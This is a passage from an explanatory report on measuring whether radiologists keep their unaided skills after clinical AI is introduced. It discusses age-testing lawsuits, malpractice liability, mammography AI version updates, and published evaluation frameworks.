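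A US lawsuit shows the legal risk of compulsory testing. Yale New Haven Hospital requires physicians and other practitioners aged 70 and over to take eye and neuropsychological tests. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sued the hospital. The court refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial (Employment Practices Solutions, *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed*, 2026), and the case was cleared for trial in October 2026 (Colvin, *Yale New Haven Hospital can't ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test*, 2026). US disability law allows employers to require medical examinations only if they are job-related and consistent with business necessity.

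Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022) reports the EEOC's claim that Yale New Haven Hospital admitted it had no evidence that testing older doctors made patients safer. Hennepin Healthcare, a Minnesota hospital system with a similar policy, settled with the EEOC, according to Open Minds' *Hennepin Healthcare System Settles EEOC Age Discrimination Complaint*.

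An AI-off test is probably easier to defend, because reading X-rays is the radiologist's job and everyone who uses the software would take the test, whatever their age. But older radiologists could still object if they lost work because they scored worse. The hospital would have a stronger defense if it could show that the test predicts performance with patients and that acting on the results helps those patients.

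In a malpractice suit, a patient's lawyer might also use a recorded prior answer or a low score against the physician. Whether a court could obtain such records depends on local law. An experiment with mock jurors suggests that reading an image before seeing the AI's result may reduce the legal risk. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 mock jurors judged a hypothetical case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of them found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% did.

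That is a large difference, but more than half still blamed the radiologist. The participants also judged only one case and saw no record of the radiologist's test scores. In earlier work by the same team, mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if they knew the AI's error rate. A hospital that measured this rate through silent deployment could therefore give its radiologists some protection when they disagree with the software. The team also found that jurors judged radiologists less harshly for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it, so radiologists still have a legal incentive to defer.

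### When the vendor updates the AI

An update to the AI can make some of last year's results obsolete. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography AI, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. The newer version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%.

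Of the 200 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, the old version gave 90 its top score and the new version gave 89. But 24 cancers lost their top score with the new version and 23 others gained one. A radiologist who had learned where the old version tended to fail would have had to learn this again for the new one, and the totals would not have shown that.

MASAI used Transpara too, and finished enrolling women two years before the newer version became available for clinical use, so its results also come from an earlier version.

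Scores from the AI-off test don't go out of date in this way, because they measure how radiologists read without any AI output. An update may still change how much skill they lose afterwards. It can also change how often they agree with the AI, how often they defer to it and which errors they need to catch. After each update, the hospital should run the new version on stored X-rays, as Larsen and colleagues did, and have experts check a sample of the X-rays whose results changed. It can then replace the seeded errors with ones the new version makes. If the vendor updates the product every few months, the hospital may have to run the full set of tests only after major changes.

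### Two published proposals

The programme overlaps with *MDEF-AI*, which proposes six steps for evaluating clinical AI after deployment. The evaluator describes the clinical setting, measures the AI's accuracy on local patients, studies how clinicians interact with it, records how they respond, measures decisions and patient safety, and tracks changes over time. The suggested measures include the share of wrong AI recommendations that clinicians accept and how often they check for themselves when the AI raises no alert.

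*MDEF-AI* is broader than the chest X-ray programme, which doesn't measure harm to patients. The hospital could measure some of that harm by counting lung cancers diagnosed within a year of an X-ray that the radiologist had called normal. *MDEF-AI* provides no validated instruments and no rule for acting on a decline, however, and Karraz and Shahin acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework.

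Their main example also shows why an unaided test is necessary. It follows a sepsis alert in an emergency department for 12 months, and they treat it as an early sign of deskilling if clinicians recheck vital signs less often. But those clinicians may just trust the tool more and still be able to recognise sepsis without it.

Karraz and Shahin also expect deskilling to reinforce itself, because weaker clinicians rely more on the AI and so get less practice. They describe the loss as essentially irreversible within a single deployment. The existing evidence doesn't support that much pessimism, since experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss after researchers withdrew their AI. The feedback loop is still plausible, and yearly tests could show whether the decline speeds up.

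*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Only two took place in real clinical practice, and only one examined changes over time. The review recommends following clinicians over time, testing how feedback affects them, and moving from laboratory studies to real practice. It also recommends measuring clinicians' attitudes to the AI, what they do with its advice, and the accuracy of the clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together.

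The chest X-ray programme covers most of this, but it doesn't measure radiologists' attitudes to the AI. Asking them how far they trust it would take a minute and could help explain why they accept or reject its output. The hospital shouldn't aim for a higher trust score, though, because Jackson and colleagues found that some explanations of the AI's output led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often. The programme also doesn't test the effect of feedback. After the first AI-off test, the hospital could give a random half of the radiologists in each group regular feedback on the errors they had missed, then compare the two halves' results the following year.

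### Who already measures skill retention

It is hard to find hospitals that regularly measure whether physicians keep their unaided skills after AI is introduced. Karraz and Shahin claim more broadly that no healthcare system has a programme to monitor clinical competency over time. That goes too far if it covers testing for any purpose, because British mammography readers receive new PERFORMS test sets twice a year.

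Adapting PERFORMS to measure the effect of AI would also take less effort than building a new programme. In the invented chest X-ray programme, the baseline and the AI-off test took 200 of the 372 hours, so a breast-screening service that runs such tests would already be doing more than half of the work.
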